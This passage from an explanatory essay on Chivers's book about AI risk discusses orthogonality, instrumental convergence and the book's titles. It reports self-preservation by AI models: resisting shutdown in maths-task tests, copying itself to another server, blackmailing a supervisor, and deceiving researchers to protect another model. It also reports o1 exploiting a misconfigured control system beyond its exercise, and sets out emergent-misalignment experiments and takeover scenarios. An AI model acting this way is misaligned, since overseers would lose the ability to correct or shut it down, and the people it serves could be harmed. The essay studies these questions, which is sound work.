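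Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, in which a machine that revised its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable ones. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom's thesis implies, but they would still have to steer the machine towards a good goal.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models have begun to show how conduct and ability change together or separately. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that they fine-tuned a well-behaved model, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of data, in this case 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions that had nothing to do with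 code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

This gives Bostrom's thesis some support, since a little extra training changed how the model treated people, yet it could still write coherent answers. Even data with no visible moral content can have this effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, although they taught it no obvious new skill.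 However, coherence is only a rough sign of ability, and alarming answers do not prove that a model has a bad final goal.

The breadth of the change fits less well with the idea that goals vary freely. Training the model to write insecure code also led to unrelated bad behaviour, as if the model had taken on the character of a malicious person. If goals varied freely, the training might have changed only the model's code. One explanation is that models learn from human writing which traits go together, and treat insecure code as evidence about its author.

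Nadaf looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, before any harmful training. The model read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as cautious. Nadaf used the difference in the model's internal activity to find patterns that track what kind of person is speaking. Patterns from four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

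Nadaf then blocked these patterns throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random patterns made no difference. Adding the patterns to the original model, without any fine-tuning, also produced misaligned answers, and the rate rose to 45.4 per cent as the patterns were added more strongly. This is good evidence that the patterns matter, but it comes from one model. Blocking them also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning taught, so the rate may have fallen to zero partly because the model didn't learn from the fine-tuning.

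Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the educational version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in measurements of the first step of training.

It is uncertain whether these clusters of traits come from human writing, because the model Nadaf examined had already been trained in good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also studied models before that training. Even then, the models' internal activity in response to the test questions could predict how well aligned their answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. This makes it more likely that part of the pattern comes from human writing.

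*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the internal structures that keep a model aligned. On this view, the model loses a restraint rather than acquiring a bad character. Nadaf produced bad answers without fine-tuning, which suggests that erosion is not the full explanation, although the added patterns could have overpowered a restraint that was still intact.

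If values come in clusters, Bostrom's sand-counting machine is still possible but a poor guide to how a language model will go wrong. A model that picks up bad traits together might resemble a human villain, which is closer to the Terminator than Chivers wanted his readers to imagine. Good traits might spread together too, which would make the designers' job easier.

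## The chess machine: why almost any goal makes a machine want to survive

The fourth step of Chivers's argument is that you can expect a machine to want certain things "whatever the AI's goal is," as he wrote in The Irish Times. His example is a machine that wants only to win chess games. It will win more games if it stays plugged in, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off. It also has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to care about Monopoly, because it would then win fewer chess games. More computing power would make it play better, so it has a reason to gather resources and improve itself.

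This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. A machine that proved theorems or made paperclips would have the same three reasons. Chivers concludes that a machine that refuses to be switched off and keeps taking in matter to build memory banks could be quite dangerous if it were powerful enough.

### Omohundro's chess robot

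The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this example before Chivers did, in a 2008 conference talk later posted on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009). The previous speaker had discussed the ethics of military robots, and Omohundro told the audience that even a chess robot could do harm, because it would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives a longer version. His robot resists learning draughts, whereas Chivers's machine resists learning Monopoly. The robot also behaves much worse. It breaks into computers and robs banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. If an engineer keeps trying to unplug it, it kills him, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

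Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's 2012 paper on orthogonality has a similar list of instrumental goals. Chivers's example covers most of the items on both lists.

| What the chess machine wants | Omohundro's drive | Bostrom's instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| To stay plugged in | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
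| To go on caring about chess | Self-protection, applied to its utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| More computing power | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |
| To become a better player | Self-improvement and efficiency | Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection |

### Counting the games

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the argument. But the argument makes several assumptions, which are easier to see with numbers.

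Suppose the machine wins 100 games a day and its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If it lets him, it will win 100 more games. If it spends half of today trying to prevent the shutdown, it will win only 50 games today, but suppose the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of working and success would let it run for another year. Its expected number of wins is then 50 + 0.5 × 100 × 365 = 18,300, which is 183 times as many as it would get by complying.

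More generally, resisting pays when the games it costs are fewer than the chance of success, times the wins per day, times the extra days. Changing one or two of the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Wins if it complies | Wins if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 18,300 |
| Success gains only one more day | 100 | 100 |
| No chance of success | 100 | 50 |
| Makers deduct 20,000 wins for resisting | 100 | −1,700 |
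| The same deduction, but success gains ten years | 100 | 162,550 |

A machine with a short-term goal has little to gain from surviving. For example, one built to win a single game and then stop would lose nothing if its owner switched it off afterwards.

The machine also needs to be able to act. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which cannot represent an owner or a plug. The objection is weaker for a language model that can read email and run commands on a computer.

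Finally, the machine in the first row puts no value on obedience. Omohundro accepts that designers could counter the drives by adding what he calls prosocial terms to the utility function. But a fixed penalty for resisting might not be enough, as the last row shows, because the longer the machine expects to run, the more it gains by resisting and the larger the penalty has to be.

### A dog that drops what it is eating

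An order to stop could change what a machine prefers, rather than just add a penalty for disobeying. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when told to. The dog would rather eat it until he objects, and then it would rather drop it. Arguments about shutdown usually consider only what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it to stop.

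If a machine gives some weight to human welfare, an urgent order to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so shutting down may become the better option by the machine's own standards. The chess machine gets no such reason to shut down, because the order isn't evidence about how many games it could win.

Thorstad therefore thinks the argument needs much stronger premises than its defenders usually state. A machine may have many goals, and survival could help with one of them while damaging the others. If the danger is human extinction, defenders must also show that the machine would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe that would ruin many possible goals. He grants that nobody knows how to build a machine that always does what people want, but says a machine that sometimes fails to do so is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning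 that it is about to kill everyone.

This is a fair criticism of the words "whatever the AI's goal is". It weakens the book's argument as a whole less, because the book has already argued, in the third step, that the machine's goals would leave people out. But it means the survival step adds little danger of its own. If the third step is wrong and the machine cares enough about people, it may have good reasons to let them switch it off.

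Designers might also try to remove the interest in survival. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained programs to collect coins in small grid worlds. A program could lengthen the game by stepping on a certain square, and an ordinary program does this whenever it leads to more coins. Cullen's team rewarded its programs for choosing long and short games about equally often, and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. The programs learned to do both almost perfectly. A chess machine trained this way would play well for as long as it ran, without giving up games to run longer.

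Thorstad objects that such a machine would be just as indifferent to harmless ways of working for longer, and that the resulting loss could be arbitrarily large. Still, the experiment shows, at least in a toy world, that a program can pursue a goal competently and have no preference for running for longer.

### Odysseus and the Sirens

Chivers devotes a separate chapter to why the machine would refuse to switch from chess to Monopoly. The chapter's title begins, "If I stop caring about chess, that won't help me win any chess games". Like the paperclip machine in Häggström's reply, the chess machine judges a new goal by its current one, and switching to Monopoly would not help it win chess games.

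Chivers uses the story of Odysseus to show how this applies to a mind more like ours. Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Peter McCluskey, a member of the Rationalist community who reviewed the book, reports that in Chivers's telling the Sirens would rewrite Odysseus's utility function. The ropes protect his present goal from that change.

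McCluskey isn't sure how anyone could verify that the Sirens change Odysseus's goals. They might only mislead him about what would satisfy the goals he already has. Suppose he scores reaching home as 10 and a shipwreck as 0. If the song changes his goals, he now scores the wreck as 20. If it changes his beliefs, he still scores a wreck as 0 but thinks a safe harbour ahead holds something worth 20. He steers for the rocks in both cases, and the ropes save him. A good chart would help only if the song had changed his beliefs.

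The same distinction matters for machines. On this argument, the chess machine has a reason to resist new goals but not new information, and it should welcome proof that its favourite opening loses, because that would help it win. Someone who wants to correct a misbehaving machine needs to know whether it has a bad goal or a false belief, because it would co-operate only in correcting the belief. Chivers could have made the small repair McCluskey suggests by saying outright that his Sirens make Odysseus want to run aground.

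McCluskey thinks the chapter title explains well why a simple AI would keep its most fundamental goals. He asks, without answering, whether the same is true of an AI with complex, human-like goals. He thinks Chivers only partly succeeds in applying utility functions to such a mind, because lay readers easily confuse subgoals with ultimate goals. For instance, a lawyer who retrains as a doctor may have changed her ultimate goal or found a better way to be useful. McCluskey puts little of the blame on Chivers, saying the Rationalists are themselves sometimes confused or have not found a way to explain their ideas to a broad audience.

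Even a simple machine can have reason to change its goals, as Häggström's captured paperclip machine does. Omohundro gives another example, a very poor machine that accepts payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

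### What the theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into mathematics. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent in a given position could do, on average, across many possible reward functions.

A small case shows how their main result works. A program at a fork can go left and be shut off for good, or go right and settle permanently in any of three rooms. A reward function gives each of these four end points a number. The program maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the number at the end point it reaches matters. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the end points in 24 ways, and the highest falls on "off" in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to go right and stay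 on. With 999 rooms instead of three, shutting down would be best in only one arrangement in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off is a single outcome with no way out, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it wherever a running agent has several outcomes to choose from. In their Pac-Man example, running into the nearby ghost ends the game on one fixed screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's usual score.

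The theorem applies to agents that behave optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and the result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward. Turner and his co-authors point out that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments and usually see only part of their surroundings. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they do not yet know when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the need for optimal behaviour and covers a broad class of systems that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting.

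Both results count possible goals, so, as with orthogonality, they predict what a real machine will do only if training is about as likely to produce one goal as another. Thorstad finds this assumption in a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who suppose that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, however strange its effects in new situations. He points out that most people who came across an unattended albino snake would leave it alone, even if they had never seen one before, because they have learned not to steal. Language models also apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones.

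### An AI with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks what such a machine, which he calls Sia, would probably do.

He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources and improving her mind would only delay the milk.

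If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of two options. But when she has more than two options or makes a series of choices, she leans towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes require her to keep her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep them two times out of three. This supports Chivers's Monopoly example, though only as a tendency.

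Sia also leans towards choices that lead to further choices, but Gallow denies that this amounts to wanting to survive. Suppose she can take a safe option, which leaves her nothing more to choose, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible plans, a Sia with random desires will probably play.

Much of Gallow's disagreement with Turner and colleagues comes from how much detail each side includes in an outcome. Turner and colleagues' models treat being off as a single outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about every detail of the world, which could include what happens after she is gone. If the world could go on in as many ways without her as with her, counting outcomes would no longer favour survival.

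This objection does not apply to the chess machine, because it cannot win any more games once it is off. People are likely to build machines with goals of this kind, because they want things done over time, and rather unlikely to build one with preferences drawn at random. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim about almost any conceivable goal more than the claim about goals that companies would pay for. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but says the idea may not help much with prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

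### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have since put language models in situations that resemble the chess example. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

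The rates of resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they explained that the models should comply even if the shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

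Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and then interrupted them. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made the instructions even clearer and told three leading models how to comply. None of the models resisted, even when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would be expected to resist in that case.

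This is good evidence against a general survival instinct in those models, but Chivers never claimed that machines would have one. His machine resists shutdown because it has a job to finish, and the models in the original test behaved similarly. Like the penalty in the chess example, the clearer instructions made obedience count for more than the task. They worked because the researchers knew in advance that the two would conflict. Someone giving a model a long assignment may not think to say which comes first, just as Mickey did not think to mention the floor.

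### Leading scenarios

In other tests, researchers supply the motive more openly. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examines a story that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, told at the Royal Institution in London. Hinton said that a chatbot had learned that a new version was about to replace it and had copied itself to another server, and that it really didn't want to be shut down. According to the essay, transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, show that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and that "nothing else matters". They then gave it an email saying that the company no longer shared that aim and was therefore shutting it down.

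Hinton gave the chess argument when the essay's author asked him about this. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like this. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, she said, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them.

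Mitchell's example is right about people, and the arithmetic of the chess machine explains why. Fetching coffee takes a few minutes, and the person fetching it cares about many other things. Her example is less reassuring when somebody tells a system to pursue one aim for years at any cost, as Apollo's researchers did. Mitchell herself warns that a model with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

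The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks that a system can care about its survival only if, like a living body, it has to keep working to hold itself together. Survival would then have to be its core goal, not a subgoal. He may be right about caring, but the chess machine only needs to calculate that it will win more games if it stays on.

Models have also resisted shutdown in scenarios without such a blunt instruction. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models that faced replacement or shutdown. According to Peter Salib, a law professor, essentially every model was willing to attempt serious wrongdoing, such as blackmail, to avoid this. In a version that Thorstad describes, a model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it threatened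 to expose him. The scenario makes blackmail an obvious move. But Anthropic reported that most models still turned to blackmail when it gave them no explicit goal, so an order to succeed at all costs cannot be the whole explanation.

A later experiment is harder to explain with the chess example. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model, sometimes by deceiving the researchers. A chess machine would let another program be shut down unless that program helped it win. The models may instead have picked up something like loyalty from human writing, as they seem to pick up other clusters of traits. They could have learned human attitudes to death in the same way, and a model that did might resist its own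 shutdown even with no task to finish.

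## The title sentence about atoms, and why the title was changed

The book's original title comes from a sentence by Yudkowsky: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The sentence joins two steps of the argument, that a clever machine need not care about people and that it will want resources.

Yudkowsky published the sentence in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky's draft of 31 August 2006 contains it, so the sentence is nearly thirteen years older than Chivers's book. Chivers quotes it exactly in The Irish Times. Weidenfeld & Nicolson's blurb for the hardback has "made of atoms", and the Church Times has "made up of atoms", but the meaning is the same.

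### The story before the sentence

In the chapter, the sentence comes at the end of Yudkowsky's scenario about an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that one week gives it more than 19,000 years of thinking time. In about a week, the AI works out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by courier, and uses them to build molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things from individual atoms. Yudkowsky admits that the scenario is "strictly something I am thinking of" and that a cleverer mind might find a better route.

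An AI with such machinery could rearrange all the matter in the solar system without robot armies or blackmail. People would die unless it chose the new arrangement with them in mind. The sentence about atoms follows, and Yudkowsky meant "atoms" literally, because the machinery he imagined builds with them.

The story gives a reason to think the machine would be powerful enough to do this. As a forecast it is weak, because each step is a guess. But Yudkowsky also assumes enormous power as an engineering precaution, like testing a bridge with a heavier load than it should ever carry. He says that if a design would hurt people given unlimited power, it is wrong however much power it turns out to have. That is a sensible way to look for faults, but it doesn't show that any machine will have such power. Someone who reads only the sentence gets neither the story nor the engineering argument.

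### What each part claims

Chivers used the words "does not hate you" because he wanted readers to stop thinking of film villains like the Terminator. A machine without malice is harder to imagine as a danger.

The clause "nor does it love you" depends on the orthogonality thesis, since a machine that became kind as it became clever would not treat people as raw material. The rest of the argument relies most on this clause, because a machine that cared enough about a person would not take their atoms, however useful they were.

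The atoms stand for resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky spelled out the reasoning in a list of statements that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to accept or deny. In the list, which Caplan (2016) reprints, a paperclip machine doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an "opportunity cost", meaning that the machine gives up the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed with it.

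An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for only about four ordinary steel paperclips. A machine that gives no weight to human life will still take the iron if those paperclips are worth more to it than the effort of collecting it. Aaronson compares the sentence with what people did to mammoths and moas, which hunters killed for meat without needing to hate them.

### Why not leave people alone?

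According to the sentence, the machine *can* use your atoms, but that doesn't mean it would. All living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. A machine that needed matter could mine the asteroids instead.

Soares answers this in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post that starts from Yudkowsky's sentence. He says a machine can use both the asteroids and us, so all that matters is whether living things contain more energy than it takes to extract it. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A solar panel would collect as much in ten days, so the gain is small, but a small gain is enough for his argument.

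His better answer is that a machine seeking energy on a large scale might surround the Sun with collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and Earth would freeze. Soares gave the same explanation in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), saying that if very clever machines rearrange the world for their own purposes, "we die as a side effect". This version is more convincing than the one about atoms, because people need sunlight, air and farmland, and a machine could take any of these without having any use for people. It also answers the objection about humanity's small mass, because it doesn't depend on the machine using anyone's body.

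The same objection can be made about sunlight, because Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine collecting that light could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that share of its energy. Yudkowsky responds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compares expecting a machine to leave the gap with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need some reason to want to send it.

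Yudkowsky also has to explain why a machine would try to capture nearly all the sunlight when a few gigawatts might be enough. He says that AI companies would regard an unambitious machine as a failure and build another. He also points to o1, a model that OpenAI was testing on a computer security exercise. The model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. It is weaker evidence that such training produces unlimited ambition, because o1 was trying to finish its assigned exercise, and nothing suggests that it pursued any further goal once it had the text.

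### Could people pay their way?

People might offer the machine something in exchange for the sunlight. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to support this hope, since it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make fifteen buns, and Sylvania takes ten hours for either job. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

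But the law compares trading with being left alone. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia might take Sylvania's land. Suppose a machine could use our sunlight to make goods it values at 77, while the most we could make for it is worth 1. It would gain more by trading with us than by ignoring us, but it would gain the most by taking the sunlight. Horses had useful skills too, but after the car arrived their work was often worth less than their feed. Soares adds that a capable enough machine could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

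This reply is sound if the machine loses little by taking the sunlight. If people could destroy much of its equipment in a fight, they would have something to bargain with, so the reply depends on the machine having overwhelming power, as the title sentence assumes. Having some power might also put people in more danger. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might find it easier to kill everyone than to guard against a rival.

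### How much would it have to care?

Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system does almost nothing to keep us safe. If engineers could make a machine care about people, he says, the solar system would not need to be large. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

He is right about a machine that cares nothing for people, but his figures also show how little care might be enough to save them. Eight hundred gigawatts is about one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing food and keeping the planet warm would take much more, but even the full $77 is a very small share of his fortune. People give up far larger shares of their wealth for wildlife reserves, museums and the wishes of the dead. Size does matter, then, once a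 machine has any concern for people, because a slight concern might not save them where resources are scarce but could where keeping them takes almost none of what the machine has.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects many people to die if misaligned AIs take over but considers literal extinction unlikely. It calls its reasoning very speculative and says that moderate disagreements about the death toll probably shouldn't much change what anyone does now.

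Soares thinks that making a machine care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. Even a machine that did care slightly might find something it liked better than humans. Some people still keep horses because they enjoy having them around, but a machine with a mild liking for company might prefer puppets of its own design.

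The title sentence mentions only hatred and love, but much of this dispute is about the attitudes between them. When Yudkowsky wrote it, he had no particular reason to expect machines to pick up any human attitudes. Language models learn from human writing and seem to acquire human traits in clusters, so it is now less obvious that complete indifference is the default. But a trait that shows in conversation might still be too shallow to restrain a far more powerful system.

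### Four titles

Before the book took its title from Yudkowsky's words, The Bookseller announced it under the working title *The Rationalists*, which focused on the community, with a subtitle that called its members "geeks". Janklow & Nesbit's early description likewise promised a "deep dive into a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture".

Falkirk's public library in Scotland and the library of the Czech Academy of Sciences both list the 2019 book with an intermediate subtitle, *The Rationalists and Their Quest to Save the World*. They may have copied details that the publisher sent out in advance. By April 2019, when Marginal Revolution printed its excerpt, the book had its final subtitle, which no longer mentioned the Rationalists.

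The paperback came out on 7 January 2021 under a new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Its subtitle, *Superintelligent AI and the Geeks Who Are Trying to Save Humanity's Future*, brought back the word "geeks" from the working title. The hardback's blurb had opened with the sentence about atoms, but the paperback's blurb left it out and described the book as being about a community. Bookshare, an online library for people with reading disabilities, kept the old blurb with the new title.

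Chivers explained the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021. The book had a new editor by the time of the paperback, and she thought it was more about the Rationalists than about AI. He trusted her judgement and agreed. He added that the reason was probably that sales "weren't great" and she hoped a new title would help, but he didn't know. Her view of the contents was reasonable, since less than half of the book makes the case that AI is dangerous.

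In the same thread, Paul Crowley, one of the Rationalists in the book, gave another reason to dislike the first title, although he preferred it himself. He said that "*loads*" of people had seen it and thought the book was about "how AI is Good, Actually". This is one man's impression, and Chivers did not say that it influenced the decision. But it is easy to believe, because the title stops before "nor does it love you" and so can sound reassuring to anyone who doesn't know the rest. The Church Times also said that the title "sounds reassuring".

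The new title caused a different confusion. Chivers said a few people thought he had written another book, and he hoped nobody would buy the same book twice by accident. His agency, Janklow & Nesbit, credits him with four books in its profile of him, counting the two titles separately.

### The sentence after the title

After the title was changed, the sentence remained a standard summary of the argument. In late 2025 it was still used this way, even by writers who disagreed with the argument or were writing about other subjects. Gauntlett reports in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books* that SJ Beard's *Existential Hope* (2025), a book about how humanity might survive several kinds of catastrophe, uses the sentence to introduce the danger from AI.

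In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier calls the sentence about atoms "the memetic quote", meaning the line that people pass around. She ends her summary of MIRI's position with it, after the claim that a machine would rapidly improve itself until it surpassed all of humanity. She considers that claim the most controversial one among people who worry about superintelligence, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend it.

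They do spend a chapter on reasons why a machine might spare people. It might find us useful, trade with us, want some altered kind of human, keep us as pets, or not care enough to kill us. Collier finds some of their replies to these reasons good and others less convincing. Her main complaint is that they could have made all of these replies in 2008, and did. The chapter with the atoms sentence was published that year.

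## "I don't expect your children to die of old age": how soon, how suddenly and how likely

The book opens with a remark that Paul Crowley, a Rationalist and Google engineer, made to Chivers: "I don't expect your children to die of old age." The remark has two meanings, that AI might kill the children along with everybody else or that it might cure ageing. Chivers, who was taken aback, explains in The Irish Times that the Rationalists expect one or the other.

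Crowley can be right only if superintelligence arrives while the children are alive and has extreme effects. He would probably be wrong if AI changed daily life as much as electricity did but people still died at 85.

### How soon

Chivers writes in The Irish Times that the median AI researcher thinks superintelligent AI is 90 per cent likely by 2075. The date matches the result of a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent their questions to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 replied.

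The 2075 date is for a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", not for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked separately how long superintelligence would take after that, and the median answer was a 75 per cent chance within 30 years. Mak, describing the book, says that "human-level intelligence" would arrive by 2075, so the mistake may be only in the newspaper article. The date is also a little early for the group as a whole, because Müller and Bostrom's averages exclude the 28 people who said that the chance would never reach 90 per cent.

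Chivers does not put much trust in such dates. He told Leslie in 2023 that even great experts can be very wrong, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilárd worked out how a reactor could produce it. He also said that researchers had brought their estimates for AGI forward after ChatGPT, from an even chance by 2065 to 20 or 30 years away.

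More recent forecasts concern narrower abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of when AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Software is a small part of human work, but it matters more than most other parts because AI is itself software.

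### How suddenly

The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one better than people at every intellectual task, could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual task. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chivers adds Bostrom's view that the jump from subhuman to superhuman intelligence could take hours or days, leaving people no time to adjust.

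Whether an explosion happens depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes a year and each one doubles the machine's ability, so ten redesigns make it 1,024 times as able.

| Each redesign takes | Time for all ten | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 2 years | 17 hours |
| As long as the one before | 10 years | 1 year |
| Half as long again as the one before | 113 years | 38 years |

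Good's argument is a reason to expect the top row, because a cleverer designer should work faster. But improvements may also become harder to find, as they often do in mature technologies, which is a reason to expect the bottom row. The argument does not show which effect is stronger.

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey mostly did not expect a sudden jump. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of machines that could do most jobs. Among the most-cited researchers, the median was 5 per cent. Chivers relies on this survey for his date, but his article does not mention these estimates of speed.

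According to Mak, the book uses AlphaGo as an example of a sudden rise in ability. The program took about a year to go from amateur level to beating the world's best Go player, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, did the same within days. This shows that a program can pass quickly through the whole range of human ability and keep improving. It is weaker evidence for Good's argument, because AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, using a learning method that people at DeepMind had designed, and it did not redesign that method. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games and learn from every result, while a machine learning medicine would often have to wait to see whether patients recovered.

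Gradual progress in AI could still end badly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, Chivers reported in the Semafor article *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

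### Why other AIs might not stop a bad one

Suddenness also matters because if one AI went wrong in a world full of AIs of similar ability, the others might be able to stop it. McCluskey thinks Chivers comes very close to covering every claim by Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a lay reader could follow, but he complains that the book gives only "vague hints" about why this defence would fail.

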